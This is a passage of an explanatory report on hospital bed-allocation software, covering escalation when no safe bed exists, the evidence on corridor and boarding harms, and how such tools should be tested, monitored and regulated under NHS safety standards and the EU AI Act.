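Opening the message should not stop the escalation timer, since the site manager may glance at it on the way to a cardiac arrest. He has to accept the case, decline it with a reason or hand it to somebody else. If he accepts but the room is no closer to ready by an agreed time, the software should pass the case on and notify him.

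The case should stay open until the patient is physically in a safe bed. Closing it when somebody promises a bed would hide any promise that later fell through. When the case closes, everyone the software contacted should be told. Otherwise, an executive may still be looking for a nurse an hour after the patient has settled in.

### The influenza patient's evening

In this invented timeline, the free bed in bay B has already gone to the woman who used to be in room A.

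| Time | What happens | What the software does |
|---|---|---|
| 18:15 | Cleaners report that room A needs another 45 minutes | Starts the clock and messages the site manager |
| 18:20 | The site manager has not replied | Passes the case to the senior nurse on duty and tells the site manager |
| 18:23 | The senior nurse accepts, finds no spare cleaner and asks whether the patient can wait longer | Names the nurse as holder of the case and sends the details to the consultant |
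| 18:30 | The consultant examines the patient and extends her limit to 19:30, with closer monitoring | Shows room A as on time again, but keeps the case open |
| 18:50 | A nurse setting up room A finds that its oxygen outlet has failed | Removes room A and messages the executive on call, who can open closed beds |
| 18:55 | The executive accepts, orders staff to open a closed single room with oxygen and asks the on-call co-ordinator about a transfer | Runs a separate clock for each plan |
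| 19:05 | The co-ordinator reports that a neighbouring hospital could take the patient at 22:00 | Keeps the transfer as a fallback |
| 20:25 | The patient reaches the reopened room | Closes the case and tells everyone involved |

The consultant solved the 18:15 problem without finding a bed, by examining the patient and judging that another half hour was safe, which only a clinician could do. If the software had extended the limit by itself, the screen would have shown the same line, but nobody would have examined the patient.

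The most damaging decision came earlier, at 17:10, when the bed manager did not ask for the closed room. The repair move had only five minutes to spare, and the bed manager had ten minutes left to request the room. If the bed manager had asked then, the patient could have been in it by 18:50. This would have meant reserving a nurse for a room that the hospital might not have needed.

The new limit passes at 19:30, but the reopened room will not be ready until 20:25. Keeping the patient in the emergency department after 19:30 would break the limit, and rooms A and D have no working piped oxygen. The executive has to decide where staff should look after her for those 55 minutes.

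## Choosing a place when every option breaks a rule

Leaving the influenza patient in the emergency department until 20:25 is also a placement, with its own space, equipment, staff and risks. The screen should list it beside the other options. Otherwise it looks like a safe default, and the executive may choose it without comparing it with the others.

Planning models have often ignored the option of having patients wait in an overflow area when no bed is free. Schäfer and colleagues compared their model with 13 earlier ones, and only one of those, from their own team, allowed for it. The earlier assignment formula has a penalty for waiting, `u_i`, but a single number can't cover both a closed cubicle with piped oxygen and a trolley in a corridor, so each needs its own line on the screen.

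If the patient is in a closed cubicle with piped oxygen, she should stay there for the 55 minutes. Bay B is full, and using room D would mean putting her on an oxygen cylinder and moving her twice within an hour. If she is on a corridor trolley, staff should swap her with a patient in a cubicle who needs it less. Fifty-five minutes in a corridor would also exceed the 45-minute threshold in NHS England's *Corridor care definition*, so the hospital would have to report it.

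Longer waits are harder to judge, because each choice has different dangers and exposes different people to them:

| Choice | Main dangers | Who bears them |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in the emergency department | Late treatment, missed deterioration | The patient, and people waiting for her space |
| Temporary care space | No piped oxygen or call bell, falls, infection | The patient and those beside her |
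| Outlying ward | Staff who know less about her illness | The patient |
| Shared room | Infection | The other patients in the room |
| Bed without needed equipment | Failure of whatever replaces the equipment | The patient, and others who share her nurse |
| Transfer | Delay, deterioration on the journey | The patient, and people who need the ambulance |

### Evidence of harm from each placement

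The evidence of harm is strongest for long waits in the emergency department. Jones, Moulton and colleagues studied 5.2 million patients admitted through England's major emergency departments between April 2016 and March 2018 (*Association between delays to patient admission from the emergency department*, 2022). Deaths within 30 days rose steadily as waits lengthened from five hours after arrival to 12 hours, the limit of accurate data. After adjustment, deaths were 8% higher than expected for waits of six to eight hours and 10% higher for waits of eight to 12 hours, according to Scimex's *When emergency department wait times exceed 5 hours, more people die*.

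Jones and colleagues adjusted for age, other illnesses, deprivation and crowding, among other things, but their list does not include how ill patients were on arrival. They also measured total time since arrival, including tests and treatment as well as boarding. *Long waits raise risk of death for admitted patients* reports that Moulton said proving cause and effect is "very difficult", though he still saw good reasons to keep stays below five to six hours.

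Roussel and colleagues (JAMA Internal Medicine, 2023) studied the wait for a bed more directly. They found that older patients in France who spent the night in the emergency department were more likely to die in hospital than those who reached a ward before the night.

Other studies of boarding cover very different patients. *Association between boarding in the emergency department and in-hospital mortality*, a systematic review, covers 12 studies, with patients ranging from those in intensive care at one Saudi hospital to cardiac arrest survivors across South Korea. Eight of the studies were retrospective. An average across such groups would be of little use in estimating the risk to a woman with influenza.

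Boarding may also leave fewer beds free later. *The impact of delays to admission from the emergency department* (Huang, Thind and colleagues, 2010) analysed 13,460 emergency visits at a Canadian teaching hospital. Patients whose admission was delayed by more than 12 hours had inpatient stays 12.4% longer than those of other patients (95% confidence interval 6.6% to 18.5%). If the delays caused the longer stays, 100 delayed patients who would otherwise have stayed five days each would use 62 extra bed-days.

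The best recent account of temporary care spaces is *Patient care in temporary care environments*, from England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB). HSSIB investigators visited seven hospitals between August and October 2025 and drew on evidence from six more. The report describes crowded trolleys, blocked fire exits and too few places to wash hands. On one ward, an older patient had just fallen while getting out of a chair that staff could not easily see. A senior sister described having to shout until somebody heard her when a patient collapsed where there was no emergency buzzer.

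HSSIB could not say how often such spaces cause harm. None of the hospitals it visited had a formal safety investigation linked to such a space, but incident reports rarely recorded the space as a factor. Some harm also appears only after the patient has left. The Israeli study of ward corridors described earlier found no large rise in deaths, but it covered inpatient wards, not emergency department corridors.

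These spaces also differ greatly. An extra bed on a ward may have a curtain and use piped oxygen from the next bed, while a trolley at the end of a corridor may have neither. One trust ranks its spaces so that staff know which to use first. A bed tool could store that ranking and the equipment available in each space.

Placing a patient on an outlying ward often breaks no rule. It is a breach only if the hospital has made specialty a hard constraint, or if the placement is allowed only during a surge and nobody has declared one.

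The harm from outlying wards is hard to separate from the harm of waiting. *Rapid transfer to specialist orthopaedic ward reduces mortality in hip fracture patients* covers 6,170 patients. Those who took more than four hours to reach the orthopaedic ward had 44% higher mortality at 30 days, after adjustment for time to surgery. They had spent longer in the emergency department and started specialist nursing later, and either could explain the difference. They also had more coexisting illnesses and lower scores on a memory test. The study suggests that hip fracture patients should have priority for orthopaedic beds, but it can't show how much worse a surgical ward would be for somebody with influenza.

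The risk from sharing a room depends on the infection, the distance between beds, the length of exposure and how vulnerable the other patients are. Influenza can spread and cause illness within days, while a patient may carry MRSA for months without symptoms, so one penalty for "no isolation" cannot suit both. The infection control team should estimate the risk for the specific bay.

When a bed lacks the right equipment, its safety depends on the substitute. Portable cylinders can replace piped oxygen, but HSSIB warns that they can run out without staff noticing. Heart monitoring is harder to replace. One hospital was trying wearable monitors for patients in temporary spaces. The monitors had identified some patients who were deteriorating, but busy staff sometimes forgot to fit them, and some lost power.

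It is hard to judge a transfer from other patients' outcomes, because hospitals choose whom to move. They keep patients they consider too ill to travel, and transfer some others for treatment that only the receiving hospital offers. Doctors at both hospitals therefore have to assess the particular patient and journey.

### Why these figures cannot become penalties

One problem with having the software add up published death rates is that staff deliberately move the sickest patients first, so the raw figures make waiting look protective. In *Intensive care unit admission from the emergency department*, patients who reached intensive care within four hours died more often than those who waited longer, but the extra risk disappeared after adjustment. *Risk assessment in the first fifteen minutes* reports the same pattern for emergency patients generally, which disappeared after adjustment for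 vital signs on arrival.

Adjusting for differences between patients does not always remove the link between delay and death. In *Delayed intensive care unit admission from the emergency department*, a study of nearly 2,000 patients, those admitted to intensive care within four hours were sicker, yet the delayed patients were more likely to die. Matching similar patients did not change this result. Delay probably harms some patients, but the size of the effect is uncertain and varies between groups.

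Jones and colleagues also report one extra death for every 82 patients delayed beyond six to eight hours. An 8% increase in deaths gives that figure only if about 15% of those patients would have died without the delay (8% of 15% is 1.2%, or about one in 82), but the average death rate in the study was 8.7%. The figure therefore seems to describe a group at unusually high risk, and it would greatly exaggerate the danger to a healthy 30-year-old.

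Studies of delay also make the wrong comparison for this decision. They mostly compare patients who waited with patients who reached a ward sooner, usually in an ordinary bed. The influenza patient can't have an ordinary bed, and these studies don't compare waiting with a room without piped oxygen.

Adding figures from several studies would also count some harm twice. A hip fracture patient who waits nine hours for an orthopaedic bed belongs to the delayed group in both the English study and the hip fracture study. Somebody would also have to choose a common unit for harms as different as a death, a case of influenza and an undignified night in a corridor.

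The studies can still help set priorities, because they support treating a long wait as a real danger and giving frail patients particular attention. For a single decision, it is more useful to identify what would make one option better than another, and then check whether it applies.

### The influenza patient without a repair move

Suppose instead that the infection control team finds at 17:10 that the woman in room A is still infectious. She can't move into bay B, so the repair move fails. The executive has no nurse for a closed room, and no neighbouring hospital can help. At 19:00 the influenza patient is in a closed cubicle in the emergency department, with piped oxygen. The patient could stay there until room A is free, which should be at 17:00 the next day. The other options are the free bed in bay B, beside three women without influenza, and room D with portable oxygen.

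Her influenza test result is due at 20:00, and a negative result could make bay B safe for her. If the consultant agrees that she can safely wait another hour in the cubicle, she should wait, and the bed manager should hold the bed in B until then. Moving her at 19:00 would expose the three women to a risk that waiting might avoid.

Suppose the test is positive. She then has 21 hours to wait for room A, and each option exposes different people to risk.

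In bay B, the three women bear most of the risk. If each has a 10% chance of catching influenza from her, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. They are on a respiratory ward, so the infection could be serious for them, and they gain nothing from the arrangement.

In room D, the patient bears most of the risk. A cylinder that holds 460 litres would last 3 hours 50 minutes at 2 litres a minute. She would need six cylinders to last until room A is free, and somebody would have to change them on time. Two-minute checks every 30 minutes would take 84 minutes of nursing time from other patients.

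If she stays in the cubicle, she keeps her piped oxygen and isolation, but she remains in a busy department that is not set up for inpatient care. If each patient normally uses a cubicle for four hours, her stay also means that about five others will have to wait somewhere else. Doctors may not have assessed those five, so nobody can be sure how ill they are.

The best choice depends on how much oxygen she needs and how long she has to wait:

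| Oxygen need | About one hour to wait | 21 hours to wait |
|---|---|---|
| 2 litres a minute, stable | Stay in the cubicle | Room D, with cylinders and regular checks |
| 15 litres a minute, or rising | Stay in the cubicle | Stay in the cubicle while staff keep looking for a piped single room or a transfer |

At 15 litres a minute, a cylinder would last only 31 minutes and she would need 42 of them. One late cylinder change could kill her, so room D is no longer a reasonable choice. The consultant should also consider whether a patient who needs that much oxygen belongs in intensive care.

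Bay B might become the least bad option if the emergency department had no closed cubicle. On a corridor trolley she would expose passing patients and staff, many of whom nobody could trace afterwards. In the bay she would have piped oxygen, and staff would know which three women she had exposed and could watch them for symptoms. This is one reason the screen should show exactly where she would wait.

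### Sharing risk between patients

Adding up risks can hide who bears them. Suppose room D gives the influenza patient a 2% chance of serious harm, while bay B adds no risk for her. Each of the three women in B would have a 10% chance of infection, and 5% of infections become serious, so each would have a 0.5% chance of serious harm. The total is 1.5% in B, lower than in D, but the three women bear it instead of the patient.

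A hospital could still reasonably choose D. Staff can explain the risk to the patient and reduce it by watching her cylinder, whereas using B would expose the other women to a danger that brings them no benefit. If her risk in D were 10%, the case for using B would be much stronger. There is no formula for how high her risk must be to justify B. Clinicians, infection control staff and patient representatives should discuss this in advance, so that an executive doesn't have to work it out at 19:00.

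Hospitals already spread risk on a larger scale. Staff told HSSIB that they were "spreading the risk" by placing extra patients on wards, which let ambulances leave to answer new calls. The Royal College of Emergency Medicine has argued that an extra patient on a ward is probably at lower risk than a growing number of people nobody has assessed. NHS England likewise says that raising the risk in one area may reduce it elsewhere and be the "least worst" scenario.

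Some hospitals move a recovering patient out of a bed and into a temporary space so that a sicker patient can have the bed. Staff often call this "reverse boarding". It makes sense if the recovering patient is well enough, and most hospitals in the investigation tried to choose patients at lower risk. But at one hospital, ambulance patients often went straight into temporary spaces, which had the least equipment, before a doctor had assessed them.

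A bed tool has no record of a person at home who is waiting for an ambulance, so its scores will tend to favour the patients it does have on record. It could at least show the bed manager how many ambulances are waiting outside and the longest time an unassessed patient has waited. Those figures would not determine where a patient should go, but they would make it clear that keeping a cubicle occupied can delay care for other people.

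### Safeguards for a breach

Once the executive has accepted a breach, staff need a plan to limit the harm. For room D, it might look like this:

| Safeguard | Plan for room D |
|---|---|
| Named decision-maker | The executive signs for the breach, and a named consultant and nurse take charge of her care |
| Mitigation | One full cylinder in use, two spares in the room and a working call bell |
| Observation | A nurse checks her breathing, oxygen level and cylinder gauge every 30 minutes |
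| Time limit | The consultant reviews her at midnight, or at once if she needs more than 4 litres a minute |
| Information | The nurse tells her what the room lacks, why she is there and for how long |
| Incident record | The bed manager records the rule broken, the options rejected and the times |

NHS England requires much of this for corridor care. Each patient must have a named consultant, a clinical plan and a designated professional responsible for their care. Staff should make hourly comfort rounds and continue to score vital signs, and patients need an easy way to call for help. Similar precautions make sense for Room D because its missing oxygen supply creates a similar danger.

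The guidance, which NHS England updated in June 2026, also lists people for whom corridor care is "never acceptable". They include children, patients with dementia, patients near the end of life, anyone who may be infectious and anyone who scores above 5 on NEWS2, a national scale based on vital signs. The influenza patient's infection rules out a corridor even if she is otherwise stable. Software should treat the list as a hard constraint. HSSIB found that staff sometimes have to place such patients in a corridor anyway, and the record should then show a breach.

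The observation plan has to work on a busy night. One hospital uses a display board that puts a flashing red box around a patient's name when checks are overdue. Several assign a nurse to supervise the corridor, sometimes covering up to 24 spaces, without giving direct care, so that someone can notice what the other staff are too busy to see. Portable call bells are less dependable because they often go missing.

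A time limit matters because temporary placements can become long ones. In some of the hospitals HSSIB visited, patients spent up to an hour in these spaces, but staff said stays could last a few days when many sicker patients needed beds. The software should search again whenever a suitable bed changes status, and contact the executive if the review time passes without a decision. Renewing the breach should require a new judgement by a clinician who has seen the patient.

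The patient also needs honest information. In its example leaflet, NHS England tells corridor patients that they will receive "safe, high-quality care" and that being there does not delay treatment. Yet its chief executive, Sir Jim Mackey, called corridor care unsafe and undignified, according to Head Topics' *NHS Normalizes Corridor Care as Flu Admissions Surge Past Last Year Levels*. Consultant cardiologist Asif Qasim argues that hospitals should be honest with patients and families when conditions fall below clinical standards, according to UA.News' *Cardiologist urges NHS not to normalize corridor care*.

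For room D, a nurse could say, "This room has no piped oxygen, so we are using cylinders and will check them every half hour. Press this button if you feel more breathless." If the hospital used bay B, it would also need to tell the three women that they had been near somebody with influenza, without identifying her.

Staff should open an incident record when the breach begins, even if nothing has gone wrong. In bay B, they would need to update it several days later, when the other women might develop symptoms. NHS England requires hospitals to monitor harm from corridor care and says they should report cases to a national patient safety service.

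National counts cannot replace the hospital's own record. The emergency department count covers a whole day, but NHS England's ward count is a snapshot at 8am. A patient who spends 22 hours in a ward corridor, from 9am until 7am the next morning, would not appear in the ward count.

### Whether standards protect patients or make corridor care normal

Some clinicians object to having such standards at all. When NHS England published an earlier version in September 2024, the Royal College of Emergency Medicine called it "normalising the dangerous" (ITV, *'Dangerous' to suggest corridor care can be delivered safely*, 2024). The Royal College of Nursing made a related complaint about the December 2025 version and asked for a funded plan to end corridor care (*Corridor care should be eradicated, not just mitigated, says RCN*).

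Once a hospital has a checklist, a leaflet and a numbered corridor space, it may stop treating the use of that space as an emergency. There are signs of this among patients as well as staff. Sawicka, in *Corridor care a last resort or the new normal*, writes that patients are beginning to accept corridor care, and that many are simply grateful that somebody has seen them. Similarly, Cameron, Wood and Howlett (2026) compare the argument that boarding can't be so bad if every hospital does it to the old acceptance of smoking and asbestos.

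Corridor care has continued under the standards. Head Topics reports that an average of 3,558 patients a day received it in England in October 2026, the highest figure since national counts began in May. Of these, 840 were outside emergency departments, compared with 669 on wards in May, according to the Royal College of Emergency Medicine's *Corridor care data welcome but accuracy and action are essential*. In December, the Royal College of Nursing's *One million on corridors by end of year* (2026) described the practice as spreading beyond emergency departments.

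These counts can't show that the standards caused the increase, because counting began long after the first standards and winter was approaching. NHS England's *Corridor Care* (2026) also warns that trusts may not apply the counting rules consistently, so some of the rise could come from better reporting.

The case for standards is that patients will be placed in corridors whether or not hospitals have prepared for them. HSSIB's *Better understanding of the use of temporary care environments needed* says hospitals may have no choice but to use these spaces. The regulator, the Care Quality Commission, takes a similar position in *New guidance for inspectors on care in non-clinical spaces*. It says such care must not become normal, but staff who have run out of clinical space need to decide on the safest possible approach.

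On its visits, HSSIB found that senior staff at several hospitals had refused to install electric points or emergency call bells in corridors because they did not want to normalise corridor care. Every hospital the investigators observed was still using temporary spaces regularly, including those that had refused, where patients were left without a call bell. Care seemed calmer and better organised in spaces that had been adapted, although the investigators did not compare patients' outcomes.

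HSSIB likens the adaptations to lifeboats, which the crew hopes never to use. The comparison is a little generous, because corridors can be in use every day. Nobody has measured whether equipping a corridor well leads managers to use it more often. It might, since the risk to each patient would look smaller.

On the present evidence, hospitals should install the call bells and oxygen, because they immediately help a patient who collapses and the deterrent effect of leaving them out is speculative. Hospitals should instead discourage routine use by requiring an executive's approval and an end time for each placement, and by publishing the number of placements.

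That count must cover every space that lacks what a patient needs, because hospitals can otherwise lower the figure by renaming their corridors. HSSIB found that some trusts reported having no temporary care spaces but used areas that met the same criteria under another name. Nuffield Trust's *Over 2 in 5 of most elderly patients wait over 12 hours* adds that too much focus on corridors could make long waits look like a problem for emergency departments alone. A bed tool can avoid relying on names by recording whether each space has oxygen, a call bell, a clear line of sight and room to isolate a patient.

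## Testing the system and deciding who answers for it

A hospital should test a bed tool in stages to catch serious mistakes before they can affect a patient. A sensible order is automated checks, a replay of past days, deliberately impossible cases, a silent run alongside staff, and then limited live use.

### Checks on invented and past patients

An automated test runs the tool on made-up patients and beds, and the tool fails if any bed it suggests breaks a hard constraint. With six yes-or-no patient needs and six yes-or-no bed features, there are only 4,096 possible combinations of one patient and one bed, so a computer can try them all after every change to the software. Rules about neighbours and surges create far too many combinations to try them all, so testers have to pick awkward ones, such as a man and a woman who could both take the same empty room, or occupancy one bed below the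 surge threshold and then exactly on it.

Someone who did not write the tool should write the checker, working from the hospital's written policy. If the tool and the checker share code that misreads the MRSA rule, both will give the same wrong answer. A pass shows that the tool follows its rules on the data it receives. If the equipment register wrongly lists oxygen in a room, the tool can pass every check and still suggest that room for a patient who needs oxygen.

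A replay runs the tool on a past day's requests, using only the information staff had at each moment. If testers leave in the actual discharge times, the tool will seem better at predicting which beds will empty than it is. Even in a careful replay, once the tool puts a patient in a different bed from the one staff chose, the rest of the simulated day no longer matches the record, and nobody knows how that patient would have fared.

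The share of placements on which the tool agrees with staff is a weak measure of its quality. Suppose tool A matches staff on 950 of 1,000 past placements, and five of its other 50 suggestions are breaches. Tool B matches on only 850, but reviewers find its other 150 suggestions safe and at least as good as what staff chose. Tool A would score higher even though it is more dangerous. Staff also made some of the old decisions with bad data or no good bed to choose from, so a tool that matches them perfectly will repeat their mistakes. Reviewers should judge each disagreement without knowing which placement was the tool's, and count breaches separately.

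Changi General Hospital judged its 64 test scenarios by this standard, and Oh and colleagues concluded that the prototype could assign beds as the hospital's staff did. The same staff had corrected the tool over nine review meetings, and the paper does not mention any unseen cases kept for a final test. Even a perfect score on 64 random scenarios would not rule out errors, since a tool that fails 4.6% of the time would achieve one about one time in 20.

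Past data may contain few cases in which no bed was safe, and the records may not identify them, so testers should build such cases themselves. They can start with the influenza patient's four beds, because they already know that no bed is safe at 17:10 and that moving the woman in room A would free one. They can then change one fact at a time. If room D gains piped oxygen, it must appear on the list. If the woman in room A is still infectious, the tool must no longer suggest moving her. If bed data stop arriving, the tool should report missing data instead of a shortage.

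At least one test case should be so large that the software runs out of time. Failing to find a bed in ten seconds does not prove that no safe bed exists, and a tool that shows the same message in both situations could lead staff to escalate unnecessarily. Test cases with no safe bed check whether the tool recognises a shortage, but they can't show how often shortages happen or what a tired bed manager does when the message appears.

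### Silent running and limited live use

In silent running, the tool receives live data and stores its suggestions, but bed managers can't see them. This exposes the tool to late data, missing entries and the real computing load. A silent stage would probably have revealed Changi's slow live performance before launch, but Oh and colleagues do not describe one.

The run has to be long enough to include rare events. If a real shortage happens about once a month, a four-week run has roughly a 40% chance of containing none. The hospital should also decide in advance what to do if the hidden suggestions expose a mistake. If a bed manager is about to put a man in a women's bay, whoever is monitoring the test should warn her, even though this spoils the comparison.

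Silent running can't reveal automation bias, because nobody sees the suggestions. Testing a simple prototype can provide some early evidence of how people use a screen. Duke's developers planned to test one with bed control staff before connecting anything to the electronic health record, according to the Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *DIHI Impact Volume 21*. The prototype showed each patient's bed status alongside predictions of who needed intensive care.

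Live use should begin on a few wards, at hours when an experienced manager can check every suggestion. The hospital also needs a written rule for switching the tool off, and a single suggested breach might be enough to trigger it.

A trial on a few wards can mislead, because the tool might improve those wards' figures by sending difficult patients elsewhere in the hospital. Randomising individual patients doesn't prevent one group from affecting the other, since a patient placed with the tool's help may take the bed that a patient in the comparison group needed. After the small trial, a hospital could use the tool across the whole site in randomly chosen weeks and compare the results with those from the other weeks. The comparison should exclude the first day or two of each week, when the wards are still full of patients placed under the previous arrangement.

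### What the published evaluations measured

Changi surveyed its bed managers in June 2022, 21 months after launch. All ten who had used the tool for at least six months replied. They had assigned beds for an average of seven years. Eight thought the tool reduced human error, and up to nine thought its suggestions met the hospital's requirements. The paper gives no count of errors before or after launch.

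The paper gives two different accounts of time saved. In the abstract, half the staff reported saving 30 minutes to 2 hours a shift. In the text, half reported some saving, and only 60% of those, three of the ten staff, put it in that range. The text is more detailed and probably right. Almost all of the five who did not report a saving wanted an upgrade to the bed management system. The hospital had set up that system's hardware more than a decade earlier to record placements and bed status.

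In Changi's most striking comparison, the prototype produced several recommendations in under ten seconds, while one manual decision took three to five minutes. The prototype's figure leaves out the time staff spend checking a suggestion before they approve it. The evaluation did not measure patient outcomes or waiting times, so it can't show that patients benefit.

A medical centre in Kaohsiung, Taiwan, has better data on waits, but for a different kind of software. *Impact of New Bed Assignment Information System* evaluates a system that replaced phone calls to the wards at the end of 2017. The system gathers information on free beds and waiting patients in one place, but a person still assigns the beds.

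The study is an interrupted time series, which fits one line to the weekly figures before a change and another to those after, then measures the jump between them. It used 53 weekly points from 2016 and 52 from 2018. The typical emergency department stay of patients who were later admitted fell by 2.82 hours.

This method accounts for a trend that had already begun, which a simple comparison of averages before and after does not. It can't rule out the effects of other changes during 2017, a year the analysis leaves out, and the study had no comparison group. The hospital had also been pressing wards to discharge patients before noon, which alone could shorten waits. Stays fell by about ten minutes even for patients who were not admitted and so never needed a ward bed. This may be because the department was less crowded or because something else had improved. The result gives some support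 for keeping bed records current, but it can't show whether ranked suggestions would add any benefit.

Duke's figures are weaker evidence because they come from a supplier's account with no study design. GE HealthCare claims a 66% cut in the time to assign a bed, but the figures in its footnote give a 62.5% cut, a difference that rounding could explain. HLTH's *Duke Health Achieves Sustainable Results by Leveraging Machine Learning* (2024), a conference listing, names a GE HealthCare manager and a Duke executive as presenters of the 66% figure. In a Business Wire release, the same executive says Duke is contributing its expertise to shape how healthcare uses AI, so Duke is not an independent judge of the product.

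Time to assignment is also only part of a patient's wait. A tool could shorten it by assigning beds that are still occupied, without getting patients to the ward any sooner.

### What to monitor after launch

Each of these measures can improve for the wrong reason:

| Measure | How to count it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Breaches | Check every patient's actual bed against the hard constraints each night | Recorded breaches also fall when staff stop recording them |
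| Time without a safe bed | Add up the hours from each confirmed shortage until the patient is in a safe bed | An average can hide one very long wait |
| Repeat moves | Count patients who move twice or more without a clinical reason | Moves also fall when outliers never reach the right ward |
| Waits by patient group | Report patients who need isolation, monitoring or a specific ward separately | One group's gain can hide another's loss |
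| Overrides by reason | Use the categories in the override log | Overrides also fall when staff stop checking |

Averages can mislead. Suppose 90 patients with ordinary needs wait four hours each and ten who need isolation wait six. After the launch, the first group waits three hours and the second waits ten. The overall average falls from 4.2 to 3.7 hours, although the patients hardest to place now wait four hours longer. The hospital should also compare waits before and after the launch for other groups, such as patients with dementia.

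Outdated data can make a well-tested tool unsafe. *The CARE Framework* (Varghese, 2026) proposes a structure for AI command centres in American hospitals that takes the reliability of source data into account. A hospital could set a maximum age for each kind of data its bed tool uses, such as 15 minutes for bed status, and stop suggestions that depend on anything older. Staff can test this by cutting off the bed data in a test system and timing how long a warning takes to appear.

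The hospital should give every rule change a version number and a start date, and the log should record which version produced each suggestion. After any change, even one that looks trivial, the hospital should rerun the automated checks and the test cases with no safe bed. For example, a new definition of "single-sex room" could leave a patient with no safe bed even though the isolation rule has not changed.

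The hospital also has to plan for downtime. The system could save a bed list every 30 minutes on a computer that works without the network, and staff should practise placing patients from it. Otherwise, new staff might never learn to work without the tool in a hospital where staff always try it first, as at Changi. When the system returns, somebody must enter the placements made by hand before it suggests anything, because a two-hour outage at 12 placements an hour leaves 24 missing.

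### England's clinical safety standards

England has two standards for managing the clinical risks of health software. DCB0129 requires the manufacturer to appoint a clinical safety officer and keep safety documents, according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. DCB0160 applies to hospitals and other organisations that use the software, and requires a hospital to assess the risks of using the product in its own wards.

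Shahidipour explains in *DCB Standards vs ISO 14971* (2026) that a hospital has a right to see the supplier's safety case report, which sets out the risks and how the product controls them. The supplier must also tell the hospital about any controls it expects the hospital to provide. For a bed tool, these might include a manager available at night to answer escalations. A hospital that builds its own tool would presumably have to do the supplier's job as well as its own.

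The hazard log records what could go wrong and who is controlling it. NHS England's *Clinical Safety*, which lists the evidence it wants from suppliers, asks for a log with version control or timestamps. An invented entry for "no safe bed" might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The software finds no safe bed, and the patient waits while nobody looks for another solution |
| Causes | Real shortage, old bed status, preference coded as a hard constraint, unfinished search |
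| Possible harm | Late treatment or unnoticed deterioration |
| Supplier's controls | Separate messages for a shortage, missing data and an unfinished search; repair moves on the same screen |
| Hospital's controls | Escalation clock, named manager on every shift, clinical checks while the patient waits |
| Evidence | Passed 200 impossible cases; the night drill took 14 minutes to reach the executive |
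| Risk | High before controls, medium after them |
| Remaining problem | Escalation may not find a bed either |
| Owner | The hospital's clinical safety officer |
| Next review | After any missed time limit, or in six months |

The log should have a separate entry for the opposite error, in which the software shows an unsafe bed as safe. Shahidipour notes that the standards cover only risks to patients. They would therefore cover the women in bay B but not a nurse who caught influenza.

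The standards probably cover a bed tool that is part of a hospital's bed management system. The consultation page for NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* gives clinical decision support systems as an example of what they cover. The page calls the standards mandatory, but the supporting information says that health bodies must "have regard to" them, which is a weaker duty. Parliament has since changed the law to allow a duty to comply, and extended this to IT suppliers from February 2026. NHS England expects future versions of the standards to use these powers.

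The current versions of the digital clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160 date from 2018. In 11 focus groups in 2025, manufacturers, care providers and safety officers called AI governance a critical gap and said compliance checks were too weak. A public consultation closed on 11 September 2026, according to NHS England's *Review of digital clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. Until the revision appears, hospitals must decide for themselves how to apply the 2018 text to software that learns from overrides.

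### Whether the software is a medical device

In the UK, whether bed allocation software counts as a medical device depends mainly on its manufacturer's intended purpose. The Medical Devices Regulations 2002 cover software intended for purposes such as diagnosing, monitoring or treating disease. A tool that matches free beds to needs entered by a clinician is mostly administrative, so it is probably not a device. The case for regulation is stronger if the software works out the needs itself, for example by using vital signs to predict that a patient can safely do without heart monitoring.

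American law is more explicit. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes software for the administrative support of a health care facility, including admissions, from the definition of a medical device. A separate exclusion covers some software that advises health care professionals, if they can independently review the basis for its recommendations. A tool that gives clinical advice to a bed manager who is not a clinician may not qualify for that exclusion.

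Neither law settles the legal status of a product that mixes these functions. A supplier could sell a simple placement tool and later change its status by adding a feature that predicts patient deterioration. Hospitals should therefore ask for the supplier's written statement of intended purpose before they buy, and again after each major update.

If the tool counts as a medical device in England, the DCB standards may still apply. Shahidipour explains that they cover device software within a health IT system, but not standalone device software.

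### The EU AI Act and emergency triage

The EU's AI Act sets extra requirements, including human oversight, for "high-risk" systems. Annex III of the Act lists "emergency healthcare patient triage systems" as high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) leave it unclear whether bed allocation tools are also high-risk.

Two of the European Commission's examples are close to bed allocation. Software that prioritises patients in an emergency department is high-risk even if it performs no clinical assessment, while software that estimates healing time for bed management falls outside the triage category. A placement tool that only ranks beds for a patient staff have already chosen looks more like the healing-time example. A tool like Changi's looks more like the emergency department example, because it gives beds first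 to the two most urgent groups of patients, then to anyone who has waited at least 16 hours, then to the rest.

Joint planning makes the distinction harder to draw. Software that never explicitly ranks patients may still determine which of two patients gets the last single room. But "triage" usually means deciding who needs a doctor first, and patients waiting for a ward bed have normally passed that stage.

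Another entry in Annex III covers eligibility for essential public services. The Commission's examples include software that shares out limited hours of home care. Hospital beds are also scarce, but a patient waiting for one has already been accepted for admission, so this entry may not apply.

A supplier can't avoid the high-risk category just by leaving the final decision to a bed manager, because the draft guidelines say that human involvement does not change a system's purpose. The exemption for narrow procedural or preparatory tasks does not cover software that profiles people, and predicting a named patient's length of stay from her health records might count as profiling. Splitting the product into one program that ranks patients and another that picks beds would not avoid the category either, because the Commission would assess them together.

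Purely rule-based software may fall outside the Act. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) start from the requirement that a product be an "AI system", and the Act's recitals exclude software that only executes rules written by people. Changi's tool contains no machine learning, but it searches for the best combination of placements, so a similar European product could be a borderline case.

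If the Act covers a bed tool through Annex III, the high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that a system already in use before the relevant date is covered only if its design changes significantly after that date. But high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed, according to *Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, published by datalawgy. That deadline could apply to tools for public hospitals.

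The Commission published its guidelines for consultation in May 2026 and may still change the examples. Most of the technical standards that would help suppliers show compliance are also unfinished. A hospital buying a tool now could ask the supplier to explain the tool's classification in writing and to bear the cost if it is wrong.

### What a bed manager can fairly answer for

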